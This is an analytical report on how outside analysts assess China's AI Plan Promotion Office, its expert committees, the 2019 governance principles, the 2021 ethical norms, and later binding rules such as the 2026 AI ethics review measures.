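# How Outside Analysts Judge the AI Safety Record of China's New Generation AI Development Plan Promotion Office

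## The Promotion Office, its two committees and what outsiders can see of them

The New Generation AI Development Plan Promotion Office (the Promotion Office) is a Chinese government body that coordinates the country's national AI plan. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) leads it, and 15 ministries and commissions send representatives. Two expert committees work alongside it. The Advisory Committee advises the government on AI strategy, and the Governance Committee wrote ethics principles in 2019 and ethical norms in 2021. Foreign analysts have studied the ministry and the two ethics texts at some length but have hardly studied the office itself, so any judgement of its AI safety record has to start by establishing which body did what.

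### The 2017 plan

The office exists because of the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. Li Meng, a vice-minister at MOST, described the plan's origins at a State Council Information Office (2017) briefing the next day. A group of senior academicians had proposed a national AI programme in July 2016. MOST, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then led the drafting, with several hundred experts contributing.

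Most of the plan concerns science and industry. The standard English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a translation project that began at the think tank New America and is now based at Stanford University. Under the plan, China's AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and make the country "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. The target for the core AI industry rises from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

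Each step also has a governance target. By 2020 China was to have its first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas". By 2025 it was to have a first body of AI law and "AI security assessment and control capabilities", and by 2030 a more comprehensive system of both law and ethics. A later chapter calls for research into civil and criminal liability, a system for tracing responsibility, and a code of conduct for people who design AI products. For safety assessment, it calls for an early-warning mechanism, systematic test methods, a shared test platform and supervision of both design and use. It puts employment first among near-term concerns and social ethics first among long-term ones. Its list of international problems to study includes "robot alienation", which is probably the chapter's closest equivalent to today's worry that people might lose control of AI systems.

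The plan's last chapter puts a high-level leading group on science and technology reform in overall charge. The State Council ordered the creation of two bodies under this group: an office inside MOST, "concretely responsible for moving the implementation of the plan forward", and an advisory committee to study long-range questions and assess major policy decisions. The chapter requires annual and mid-term evaluations of progress, but it gives the office no power to test AI systems, inspect companies or punish anyone.

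### The launch in November 2017

MOST held the kick-off meeting on 15 November 2017. The fullest English account of the people involved is *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. According to CSET, the Promotion Office and the Advisory Committee were both created at this meeting, where Wang Zhigang, soon to become minister, announced the committee.

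Triolo and Goodrich (2018), two analysts of Chinese technology policy, give a slightly different account in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*. They call the body the "Implementation Office", another translation of the same Chinese name, and write that the State Council established it in September, two months before the public launch. They also count 15 agencies in addition to MOST, while CSET counts 15 in all. These differences matter little. Their report that three separate organisations of the People's Liberation Army sat in the office is more important, because it suggests that the office's remit was broad and far removed from consumer protection or product safety.

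The day's business was mainly industrial. According to USITO's *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan*, a notice from a trade group for American technology companies in China, MOST named four companies to build national "open innovation platforms": Baidu for self-driving cars, Alibaba for smart cities, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for voice technology. MOST's leaders also said that government, industry and academia needed to address the dangers AI posed to employment, ethics and privacy.

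In early 2018, Triolo and Goodrich described the office's job as coordinating the ministries, including their work on very large research projects, and leading the government's dealings with the big private companies. They thought MOST's lead of the office was only "nominal" and the NDRC was equally influential, because it could hand out subsidies quickly and at its own discretion. They expected legal and regulatory questions to fall mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, rather than to MOST. The CAC later wrote the country's main binding rules on algorithms and generative AI.

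Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering heads the 27-member Advisory Committee. CSET counts 16 other academicians, three researchers, two professors and five people from industry. Four of the five came from the companies that received the national platforms, and the fifth, Yu Kai, founded the chip company Horizon Robotics. Wang Zhigang said the committee would advise on "major deployments" in AI. Min Wanli of Alibaba, an industry member, told a Chinese business newspaper that the committee's job was to give the government professional, strategic guidance, above all on developing the AI industry.

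None of the committee members in Triolo and Goodrich's table specialises in AI safety or ethics. Their fields range from facial recognition and microelectronics to immunology, city planning and defence electronics. The closest matches are Li Bin, a cybersecurity specialist from a state centre for evaluating information security, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor who works on innovation and the globalisation of technology. A committee like this can offer plenty of advice on where to put research money, but it is unlikely to produce a safety programme.

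### The Governance Committee

MOST filled part of that gap in early 2019 with a separate body, the National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee (also translated as "Specialist" or "Professional" Committee). Xue Lan became its chair and is the only person on the first member lists of both committees. In New America's *Translation* (2019), he said its mandate was to research policy recommendations for AI governance and identify areas for international cooperation. China Daily's *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* similarly describes it as a board of experts examining the effects of AI on law, ethics and society.

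The committee started with seven members: Xue, Li Renhan of Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun of Peking University, Gao Qiqi of the East China University of Political Science and Law, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com and Yin Qi of the facial-recognition company Megvii. None of the four companies with seats on the Advisory Committee and national platforms had a member on it. Non-members could still offer advice, and New America notes that the investor Kai-Fu Lee reportedly sent written recommendations to the first meeting.

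Sources disagree on when MOST founded the new committee. New America gives March 2019, while Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, gives February. The Promotion Office's annual work conference on 15 February 2019 may explain the difference. CSET, citing MOST's website, records that the whole Advisory Committee attended. Officials may have announced the new committee there and published its membership some weeks later, which would make both dates right, but this is a guess. MOST's notice of the conference has not been found, and CSET's summary covers attendance but not announcements.

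### Who signs what

The signatures on the main texts help to separate the bodies.

| Text | Date | Signed or issued by | Part played by the office and committees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 plan | July 2017 | State Council | The plan orders the creation of the office and the Advisory Committee |
| Governance Principles (the 2019 Principles) | 17 June 2019 | Governance Committee | The Governance Committee is the author |
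| Guidelines for AI pilot zones | 29 August 2019 | MOST | The office coordinates; members of both committees help to vet applications |
| Ethical Norms (the 2021 Norms) | 25 September 2021 | Governance Committee | The Governance Committee is the author |

The Promotion Office has signed none of them. Its clearest documented task is in the third row, on pilot zones. These are cities, and a few counties, where MOST supports AI demonstrations, policy trials and long-term "social experiments" on how AI changes behaviour, jobs and incomes. In CSET's translation of the 2019 rules, *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone*, MOST promises to make full use of the office's "coordinating role". But MOST organises the experts, weighs their comments and approves each zone.

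Zeng Yi told Liu that the first zones, Beijing and Shanghai, would show more concrete ways of putting the 2019 Principles into practice. That would link the office to AI governance, but the conditions for becoming a zone do little to support it. A city needed research institutes, a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan, good infrastructure and a local government willing to pay. "Security management" is listed among the subjects for policy trials, but a city did not have to show any competence in safety to qualify.

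Secondary sources often blur these distinctions. Only the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee (2019) signed the Chinese text of the 2019 Principles. MERICS, a Berlin institute for China studies, says in *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* that MOST issued the Principles and an expert group drafted them. The AGORA database of AI policy, in its entry *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence*, lists the text as an enactment of "the Chinese central government". Liu calls the committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government", though it consists of seven experts, two of them company employees.

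MERICS still has some grounds for its view. In October 2019 Li Meng listed the founding of the committee and the release of the Principles among the ministry's own steps to carry out the 2017 plan, according to Huanqiu's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019), a news report on an AI conference in Beijing. The ministry clearly backed the Principles, but that is different from issuing a regulation, and even further from an act of the Promotion Office.

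### What outsiders can see

Foreign readers know these bodies through what Chinese authorities choose to publish and what a small number of people then translate. CSET translates policy documents and adds footnotes, links to the Chinese originals and short introductions. Its list of MOST documents includes the adviser profiles, the pilot-zone guidelines and a scheme for recruiting foreign scientists. DigiChina translates laws, plans and white papers and publishes commentary by specialists. Translators and analysts are sometimes the same people. Paul Triolo, for example, helped translate the 2017 plan and then co-wrote the early description of the office discussed above. Both projects handle texts carefully, but their staff cannot observe these bodies' meetings.

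The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", which makes it hard to translate. The fifth of the 2019 Principles uses it three times. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) renders it as "secure/safe" in the heading, then as "safety/security", and as plain "security" in the phrase "AI security assessment". Liu uses "safety" in the heading. The heading's full phrase, "secure/safe and controllable", is also a stock expression in Chinese digital policy, and New America's *Translation* of an industry pledge from the same spring notes how well it fits broader trends in that policy. Readers who see only "safety" may think of research on keeping advanced AI under human control, while "security" alone may suggest network defence or state security. The Chinese supports either reading, and often both. The plan's 2025 target for "AI security assessment" presumably has the same ambiguity,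 which makes it hard to say what would count as meeting it.

Outsiders can also learn of a decision weeks after it was made. CSET's *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* compares the dates on MOST's approvals with the dates they appeared online. The ministry posted most of them within days, but four notices dated 23 January 2020 did not appear until 9 March, more than six weeks later. That delay may have been exceptional, since those were the first weeks of the Covid-19 epidemic.

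There is even less public evidence of meetings. Apart from the launch, CSET found Chinese media reports of only one event that the entire Advisory Committee attended, the conference of February 2019. Smaller or unreported meetings may well have taken place. Even specialists could miss the reported conference. The *DigiChina Digest* of 22 February 2019 (Tai, Jonkhout and Webster, 2019), published a week after it, covers 5G trials and a survey of hackers but doesn't mention it. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, keeps a register of national AI policies. The register's entry for the Promotion Office gives only its Chinese name and empty headings such as status and start year, and the entry for the Governance Committee is just as bare. A technical fault on the site could explain some of the blanks, so they show little except that the register is not much help.

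The latest known dated mention of the office is in the pilot-zone guidelines of August 2019. MOST replaced those guidelines in September 2020 with a revised version, which CSET has also translated. No later report of a meeting, a change of membership or a dissolution is known, so it is unclear whether the office still meets. The lack of reports is poor evidence that it has closed, since Chinese coordinating bodies can work for years without publicity.

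The plan is still a reference point. In March 2024 another MOST vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, cited it in a speech on government AI policy, according to the China Development Research Foundation's seminar summary, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024). But newer activity has appeared under other names. Jiang and Cao's *Wuzhen summit* (2024) reports that the CAC announced a new AI Experts Committee that year to promote China's views on how to govern the technology. In August 2026 a vice-minister of industry and information technology told reporters about work on AI ethics review in several cities. Xinhua's account, *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026), does not mention the Promotion Office.

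### What "safety record" can mean here

Analysts can judge the Promotion Office's safety record only by the documents that have come out of the system around it, and by the influence of those documents on later rules and on how Chinese researchers and officials think. The office publishes no test results or accounts of accidents and the response to them, which would make up an AI company's safety record, and no record of inspections, orders or fines, which would make up a regulator's. The 2017 plan did not equip it to do so.

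The plan's dated targets are a firmer yardstick, up to a point. The Governance Committee published its Principles before the 2020 deadline for the first ethical norms. But the State Council set those targets for the whole government, and several ministries with more money and legal authority than MOST shared the work.

Analysts who praise the 2019 Principles are judging a committee of seven, and those who criticize MOST for losing ground to the CAC are judging a ministry. To judge the Promotion Office from either, they would need to know what its member ministries discussed and what they decided as a result, and the public record does not contain that.

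## The 2019 principles and 2021 ethical norms, and how analysts received them

The Promotion Office's closest known link to the two ethics texts is that it set up the committee that wrote them. The official Chinese announcement of the 2019 Principles says the office founded the Governance Committee, while New America credits MOST. Both can be right, since the office is part of MOST. The committee made the Principles its main task for the year, and it collected suggestions online and held repeated expert discussions before publishing the text.

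### From eight principles to 25 articles

The Principles are about two pages long and apply to everyone involved in developing AI. Their eight headings are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. Most of the text under these headings consists of goals rather than instructions. "Inclusion and sharing", for example, covers green development, regional inequality, help for disadvantaged groups, and the avoidance of data monopolies. "Agile governance" means finding and fixing risks promptly as AI develops, and includes a clause on more advanced systems.

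The 2021 Norms are longer and better organised. AGORA's full English text, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has 25 articles. Six basic requirements apply to everyone: human well-being, fairness, privacy and security, controllability and trustworthiness, accountability, and ethical literacy. Another 18 requirements depend on what a person or organisation does with AI.

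| Activity | What it covers | Specific requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Planning, making and applying rules, allocating resources, supervision | 5 | Use power properly; monitor risks and give early warning |
| Research and development | Science, technology and product development | 4 | Improve data quality; avoid bias |
| Supply | Production, operation and sales | 4 | Tell users that a product contains AI; plan for emergencies |
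| Use | Buying, consuming and operating | 5 | Avoid misuse; report flaws and gaps in the law |

"Management" is largely the work of government, so the Norms address officials as well as companies.

### Privacy as a worked example

Under the fourth of the 2019 Principles, a company that sells face-recognition entry gates, for example, should respect visitors' privacy and their rights to know and to choose. The same principle also covers setting boundaries for collecting, storing and using personal information and improving the means of withdrawing consent, but the Principles don't specify who should do this.

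The Norms require more of the company. It must handle personal information lawfully, in good faith and only as far as necessary (Article 3). While developing the gate, it must follow data law at every stage from collection to disclosure (Article 11). Once it sells the gate, it must monitor quality so that design faults don't expose people's data (Article 15). It must also tell people that the gate uses AI, explain what the system can and cannot do, protect their right to consent and offer a simple way to opt out (Article 16). Article 16 improves on the Principles because a visitor could see at once whether the company had complied.

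The Norms leave most of the checking to the company itself. Article 10 calls on developers to review their own work. AGORA's translation says "self-censorship", which the phrase in MOST's Chinese text, *ziwo shencha* (自我审查), can mean in other contexts. Article 13, which is about bias, calls for stronger ethics review of data collection and algorithms but doesn't say who should do it. The definition of management includes supervision, but no article assigns a particular agency to inspect the company. The Governance Committee explains the Norms and guides their implementation (Article 23). Government departments, companies and universities "may" write more detailed rules (Article 24).

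The Norms provide for no consequence if the company ignores all this. They forbid it to evade investigation but give nobody a duty to investigate. A visitor would have to turn to other law. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2024* (2024), a guide to legal practice, lists the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law among the laws that govern AI in China. A visitor could also go to court. According to MERICS, someone sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou over this kind of gate in 2019 and won.

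### Verdicts on enforcement

CSET notes in the introduction to its translation, *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), that the document does not specify any means of enforcement or mention punishments. The text of the 25 articles confirms this. The OECD's register classes the text as "non-binding" in its entry *Ethical Norms for New Generation AI*, but the entry's description repeats CSET's sentence almost word for word, so it should not count as a second opinion on enforcement. AGORA labels the Norms "proposed" but "not yet enacted". That looks like a mistake, since Article 25 puts them into effect on the day of publication, although as guidance rather than binding rules.

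The longest outside assessment is the MERICS study *Lofty Principles, Conflicting Interests* (Arcesati, 2021). It came out in June 2021, three months before the Norms, so it can assess only the 2019 Principles and other early codes. Rebecca Arcesati found a large gap between broad principles and the standards, laws and company rules needed to put them into practice. She accepts that other countries have this gap too, but thinks it is wider in China because the Communist Party puts state control and political security above individual rights.

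Arcesati's evidence from three sectors is mixed. In healthcare, the authorities had issued a dozen policies, standards and assessment criteria, mainly regulating medical AI as medical equipment, which did little about biased algorithms. Existing ethics committees had no authority over the technology firms that built most of the systems, and in several provinces and cities the committees lacked people who understood AI. There was more progress on self-driving cars. After several fatal accidents, officials gave safety more weight, and the state planning agency lowered its earlier market-share targets in 2020. But Arcesati credits this progress to regulators, companies and standards bodies, and doesn't trace any of it to the Principles.

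Surveillance is her strongest case. A Megvii executive sat on the committee that wrote the Principles, and she cites reports linking the company to software for tracking ethnic minorities. Alibaba and iFlytek both had seats on the Advisory Committee. Alibaba developed facial recognition that could pick out Uighurs, and iFlytek supplied speech technology that helped police monitor communications in minority languages. Megvii had its own AI ethics committee, with a whistleblowing procedure, but one foreigner listed as a member said he had never joined.

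Arcesati worked from policy documents, company filings, academic articles and other people's investigations. These sources are good evidence of what companies sold but weaker evidence of what happened inside them, and she says it is unclear whether ethics declarations changed how companies developed products. The sources also support criticism of the companies and the police more directly than criticism of the Governance Committee, which had no power to stop a sale.

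Arcesati's study also mapped ethics initiatives in the AI pilot zones, which the Promotion Office helps to coordinate. As of March 2021, Shanghai had set up a governance working group, Jinan planned a governance committee, and Tianjin had tasked think tanks with building a governance platform. Other zones had made only general pledges. The map covers plans as well as work under way, so it can't show whether any of this made AI safer.

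The best-known judgement of MOST is in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* (2022), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan compared three parts of the Chinese bureaucracy. The CAC was writing rules for online algorithms. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was developing ways to test and certify AI systems, and had issued its first certificates for facial recognition in November 2021. Sheehan called MOST's approach the "lightest" because the ministry issued ethical guidelines and relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves. He noted that international bodies such as UNESCO worked similarly, but he thought the approach was out of step with China's increasingly hands-on treatment of technology companies, and that this could make it less effective.

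Arcesati seems to have said the opposite a few months earlier. She told Shen, in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time*, a report for the South China Morning Post, that China was choosing a "heavy-handed model". She also called the Norms the government's first specification on AI ethics, which it had previously addressed only with high-level principles. The two analysts probably disagree less than it appears, because a government with large ambitions can still give one of its ministries weak tools. Arcesati was describing how much social change the Chinese state wants to manage, and Sheehan was comparing the tools each agency had for managing it.

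### Are the texts a fig leaf?

Some readers dismissed the Norms because of what the Chinese state does with AI. A commentary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute called it "quite mystifying" that a country known for tracking Uighurs with facial recognition should publish an ethics code. Sheehan understood the temptation to see the new initiatives as a cover for surveillance, and he did not dispute the abuses. But he argued that anyone who dismissed the initiatives would miss regulatory changes with consequences for AI development and national security well beyond China.

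That argument is persuasive for Chinese AI governance as a whole, but less so for the 2021 Norms. Most of Sheehan's examples of real change, such as a draft requirement that companies be able to explain their algorithms' decisions, come from the CAC and the MIIT think tank. For MOST, he only predicted that many practical questions about trustworthy AI would first come up in the company ethics committees it was encouraging. He also noticed that the CAC's three-year plan for algorithms mentioned such committees, and thought another ministry had probably asked for this. If so, MOST's ideas were reaching a stronger regulator, though that is an inference from the wording of one document.

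### How participants describe their own work

Members of the Governance Committee did not present the Principles as enforceable either. Zeng Yi told Zhang (2019), in *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications*, that many AI scientists and engineers have no training in judging the long-term effects of their work. He considered education the key to putting the Principles into practice. Li Renhan wanted experts to help legislators write timely rules, but also wanted regulation to "leave room for exploration and growth". Xue Lan, the chair, was more defensive. He told Liu that lax regulation did not explain China's fast progress in AI, and pointed to the Principles as a sign of how much attention the government paid to regulation. CSET's note fits poorly with Xue's claim about government attention, but it is compatible with the views of Zeng and Li, who saw a voluntary text as a reasonable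 place to start.

Chinese scholars' articles on the subject need to be read with their authors' positions in mind. Pan Yunhe, who heads the Advisory Committee, co-wrote *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, a 2020 article on the 2017 plan in Nature Machine Intelligence. Huang Tiejun, a founding member of the Governance Committee, co-wrote *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), published in Engineering. Huang was discussing principles he had helped to write, and the article's conflict-of-interest statement does not mention his committee seat.

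Wu and colleagues treat ethics largely as an engineering problem. To protect privacy, for instance, they recommend federated learning, in which several institutions train one model together without pooling their data. They consider most such tools too immature for wide commercial use. They also correctly count China among the major governments with national AI ethics initiatives, but having an initiative is little evidence of results, and their survey does not measure whether companies or public agencies follow the Principles.

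### Shared words and the EU comparison

Fung and Etienne (2021), in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science*, compared the Principles with the seven requirements for trustworthy AI drawn up by the EU's expert group. Both lists include fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, but Fung and Etienne argue that the meanings differ. In their reading, the EU text protects individuals from specific harms, while the Chinese one guides developers towards the good of society. On fairness, the EU group singles out gender, ethnicity and disability, while the Chinese committee writes about regional disparities and data monopolies. On privacy, European rules restrain both companies and the state. The Chinese principle, they say, is aimed only at companies and malicious actors, and the state "retains full access" to personal data.

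Some of their textual evidence is weak because they relied on China Daily's English version. They contrast a European "must" with a Chinese aim of eliminating bias "as much as possible", but neither the Chinese text nor New America's translation contains that qualification. Their other example, that developers should "continuously improve" transparency, does match the original. On privacy, China Daily's version is stricter than the Chinese. It says theft and leaks of personal data are "strictly prohibited", while the committee wrote only that it opposed them (反对). The 2021 Norms use the stricter "must not" (不得). The European guidelines were also voluntary, so their "must" had no more legal force than the Chinese wording.

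The phrase "human rights" has a similar problem. Arcesati warns that its use in the Principles does not signal support for liberal democratic values. Both English versions use the phrase, but the Chinese is *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), roughly "the rights and interests of humanity". The Norms use the standard term for human rights, *renquan* (人权), but its meaning may still differ from the European one. Beijing Review (2023), a state-run magazine, links the Norms to the view that "living a happy life is the primary human right", which puts welfare ahead of limits on state power.

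The most important difference is over privacy, and it lies in Chinese law and practice rather than in the wording of the texts. According to Arcesati, China's data rules restrict companies but leave the government almost free to collect and use personal data for policing. The fourth Principle contains no exemption for the state, and Article 7 of the Norms, which Fung and Etienne do not discuss, requires people who manage AI to protect privacy and forbids them to misuse their power.

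Fung and Etienne attribute this to a Confucian tradition of trust in the state, and say that Chinese citizens readily accept it. That part of their argument is weaker, because the surveys they cite measure general trust in AI and in government, not consent to particular uses of data. Arcesati cites a 2019 survey in which more than 70 percent of respondents worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. She also recalls the anger on Chinese social media in 2018, when Baidu's chief executive said that Chinese people were more willing to trade privacy for convenience. Fung and Etienne conclude that the Chinese and European guidelines complement each other and countries should adopt them together. For privacy, adopting both would still leave open whether the rules bind the state.

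## Whether the ethics texts led to binding rules

The 2019 Principles and the 2021 Norms are not binding, but China now has binding AI rules that place duties on named parties and give an authority the means to enforce them. The CAC wrote one group of these rules, on online algorithms and generative AI. MOST and later MIIT wrote the other, on ethics review, in which a committee can approve a project, require changes or refuse it. The CAC's regulations show little sign of influence from the ethics texts. The review rules are much closer to those texts in wording and come partly from the same ministry, so influence is more plausible, but it is also harder to tell whether the similarities come from the texts themselves or from a shared background.

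### The CAC's regulations

The CAC's first AI regulation, signed in December 2021, covers recommendation algorithms, which choose the news, videos or goods that people see online. It gives users the right to switch recommendations off and requires platforms to adjust lists of popular topics by hand to match official values. Companies that schedule workers by algorithm must protect those workers' pay and rest. The second regulation, from November 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound and video made or altered by AI, and requires a visible label on anything likely to mislead the public. The third, from July 2023, covers generative AI services such as chatbots.

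Developers whose algorithms can sway public opinion must file details in a CAC registry and assess their own security. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, reports that officials came to use the registry much like a licensing system for generative AI, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The rules also seem to have changed products. The delivery company Meituan said in its filing that its algorithm makes four estimates of each delivery time and uses the longest.

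A year earlier, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Sheehan had described the making of such rules as a "policy funnel" with four layers. A new technology or a public scandal creates the need for a rule. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology shape how officials define the problem. Scholars, companies and journalists then debate remedies, and party and state bodies write the rule. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan applies the model by starting from a finished regulation and looking for the first appearance of its terms and requirements.

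The rules on recommendation algorithms trace back to Toutiao, a news app that chose stories by each reader's tastes. Its founder said in December 2016 that it needed no editor-in-chief, and the party's main newspaper rebutted him that month. In September 2017 the newspaper's website published attacks on such algorithms on three consecutive days. The deep synthesis rules trace back to a face-swapping video that spread in February 2019. By then the CAC was turning to an industry alliance, led by MIIT's think tank, to study both technologies. The CAC had therefore chosen both as targets before the Governance Committee published the Principles in June 2019.

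Later additions to the rules came from other sources. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that the clause on workers came from public anger over a 2020 magazine exposé about delivery drivers. The term "deep synthesis" came from a report by the technology company Tencent, which wanted a less alarming term than "deepfakes".

MOST has a small part in this account. Sheehan credits the ministry with a large role in the 2017 plan and the early ethics documents, but he writes that it took "a back seat" on the more targeted regulations. It signed neither of the first two, though it was one of seven bodies that signed the final generative AI rules. His 2024 diagram of the funnel shows the Governance Committee as a group of advisers and Xue Lan and Zeng Yi as academics. This links the committee to the regulations, but only weakly, since more than a hundred experts may advise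 on a single regulation and Sheehan traces no provision to the committee or its texts.

The best argument for some influence is that the CAC's three-year plan for algorithms, dated 17 September 2021, mentions company ethics committees. Sheehan suspected a ministry of asking for this, and it may be MOST, which is on his 2023 list of signatories. But the plan is guidance, and it came out eight days before the Norms. The CAC's draft on recommendation algorithms includes a right to switch recommendations off, which resembles the Norms' opt-out clause. But the draft came out a month before the Norms, so the dates give no reason to think that the CAC took the idea from them. Sheehan could also easily miss a private suggestion from a committee member, because most drafting happens behind closed doors.

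### MOST's changing rank

Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, name MOST as the key agency from 2017 to early 2020, when there was little regulation. From 2020 the party cracked down on technology companies, the CAC became dominant, and MOST was "important but clearly secondary". Content control became the top goal, ahead of the safety and ethical questions then gaining attention in the West. After the release of ChatGPT, the NDRC also gained influence because the leadership wanted growth. That fits Triolo and Goodrich's early view that the NDRC mattered as much as MOST.

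Sheehan's own evidence suggests that the change in 2020 was less abrupt. The CAC ordered app stores to block Toutiao for three weeks in April 2018, and in late 2019 it issued two regulations that touched on deepfakes and recommendation. It took these steps while MOST was supposedly in the lead. MOST's job was to organise research, while the CAC policed the internet. MOST never really controlled binding rules on AI, so it had little authority over them to lose when the CAC expanded.

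Singer and Sheehan, writing in July 2025, did not identify the key agency for the most recent period. They also focused on the CAC's regulations and paid little attention to ethics review, where MOST had been more successful.

### From research ethics to AI ethics review

On 28 July 2021, two months before the Norms appeared, MOST published draft guidelines on ethics in science and technology. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a version of them in March 2022 as the Opinions on Strengthening the Ethical Governance of Science and Technology (the 2022 Opinions). None of the Governance Committee's texts became policy at that level. Sheehan describes the Opinions as focused on ethics mechanisms for scientists and technology developers, with particular concern for AI, life sciences and medicine.

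MOST's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) followed with detailed rules. The official notice lists ten issuing bodies, MOST first and MIIT third, and records the consent of the party's Central Science and Technology Commission. The measures cover every field of research. Organisations working in life sciences, medicine or AI must have an ethics committee if their research involves ethically sensitive areas, and others may set one up.

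Gu and colleagues (2023), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe these measures as an extension of China's existing ethics review, which had concentrated on life sciences and medical research. Regulators widened it as AI and gene editing advanced. Their list of earlier policies begins with a 2019 plan for a national science ethics committee and includes neither of the Governance Committee's texts, though the lawyers don't present it as complete.

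MIIT then led work on a version for AI. Eleven bodies, including MOST and the CAC, backed the August 2025 draft, MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). MIIT and nine other bodies issued the final trial measures, which are dated 20 March 2026 in the Chinese text reprinted by the Institute of Physics, Chinese Academy of Sciences. MIIT announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). They took effect on the day of issue, so they were apparently in force for two weeks before the announcement.

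### How a review works under the 2026 measures

CSET's May 2026 translation is of the draft, which differs from the final text on several points. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* contains a full English version of the final measures, but its introduction sometimes goes beyond what the articles state.

Suppose a company wants to develop software that adjusts the dose from a hospital drip without waiting for a nurse. The project falls under the measures, which cover AI research and development that may pose ethical risks to life and health, human dignity, public order, the environment or sustainable development. The final text refers back to the 2023 rule on which organisations need a committee, and a company working on medical AI would almost certainly need one. The draft had required committees only of organisations "with the necessary prerequisites".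 Under Article 12, organisations without a committee must send their projects to an outside service centre, although Geopolitechs writes that every organisation developing AI must have a committee.

The project leader submits a plan covering the algorithm, data sources, tests and intended users, with a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written promise to follow ethics rules. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and at least five members must attend the review meeting. They examine human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, accountability, and privacy. For the drip software, controllability would probably matter most. The committee would ask whether the system can handle extreme situations, whether a nurse can intervene, and what the company would do in an emergency.

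The committee has 30 calendar days after accepting the application to approve the project, send it back for changes or refuse it, and can extend the deadline in complex cases. Geopolitechs translates the middle option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese (修改后再审) means the committee reviews the project again after the changes. A company that objects has three working days to appeal. If its grounds are sufficient, the committee must make a new decision within seven working days.

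The drip software would also need a second review by outside experts, because it belongs to one of three listed types of project:

- systems that combine human and machine and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms, applications and systems that can mobilise the public or steer opinion;
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health.

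A private company applies to its provincial authority for this second review, while enterprises and institutions under the central government apply to the relevant ministry. A panel checks whether the first opinion followed the rules and was reasonable, and replies within 30 days. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion. The same service centre cannot carry out both reviews of a project, a safeguard that the draft lacked.

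After approval, the committee must generally review a project at least every 12 months, or every six months if it is on the list. It can suspend or end a project if the risks change. Two committee members can handle minor changes and projects with no more than everyday risk. In a public emergency, a review should generally take no more than 72 hours. For listed projects, the stage before outside experts review the project should take no more than 36 hours.

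Article 26 lets a listed project skip the second review if it already needs registration, filing or approval under the CAC's rules on deep synthesis, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, provided that those procedures also cover ethics. A chatbot that could steer public opinion might therefore go through the CAC's filing process without review by an expert ethics panel. MIIT's science and technology department presented the exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies in its official explanation of the measures. No article of the measures requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs writes that they must.

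The measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other legislation. Organisations must register their committees and listed projects on a national platform and report every year. These duties and the threat of investigation make the measures binding rules, unlike the Norms. It is less clear what would happen to a company that skipped a review without harming anyone, since three of the four named laws mainly concern networks and data.

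MIIT is still working out how to apply the measures. In May 2026 it launched a pilot for AI ethics review and services in provincial-level regions that have national pilot zones for AI industrial innovation and application, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The report gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as reasons for the pilot. These zones belong to an MIIT programme and are separate from those the Promotion Office coordinates for MOST.

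### Testing the line of descent

The preamble to the Chinese text of the Norms presents them as a way to carry out the 2017 plan and spell out the 2019 Principles in more detail. Neither set of review measures names the Norms as a basis. The 2023 measures cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and the 2022 Opinions, and the 2026 measures cite both of these along with the 2023 measures. Both sets also refer to other laws and provisions without listing them.

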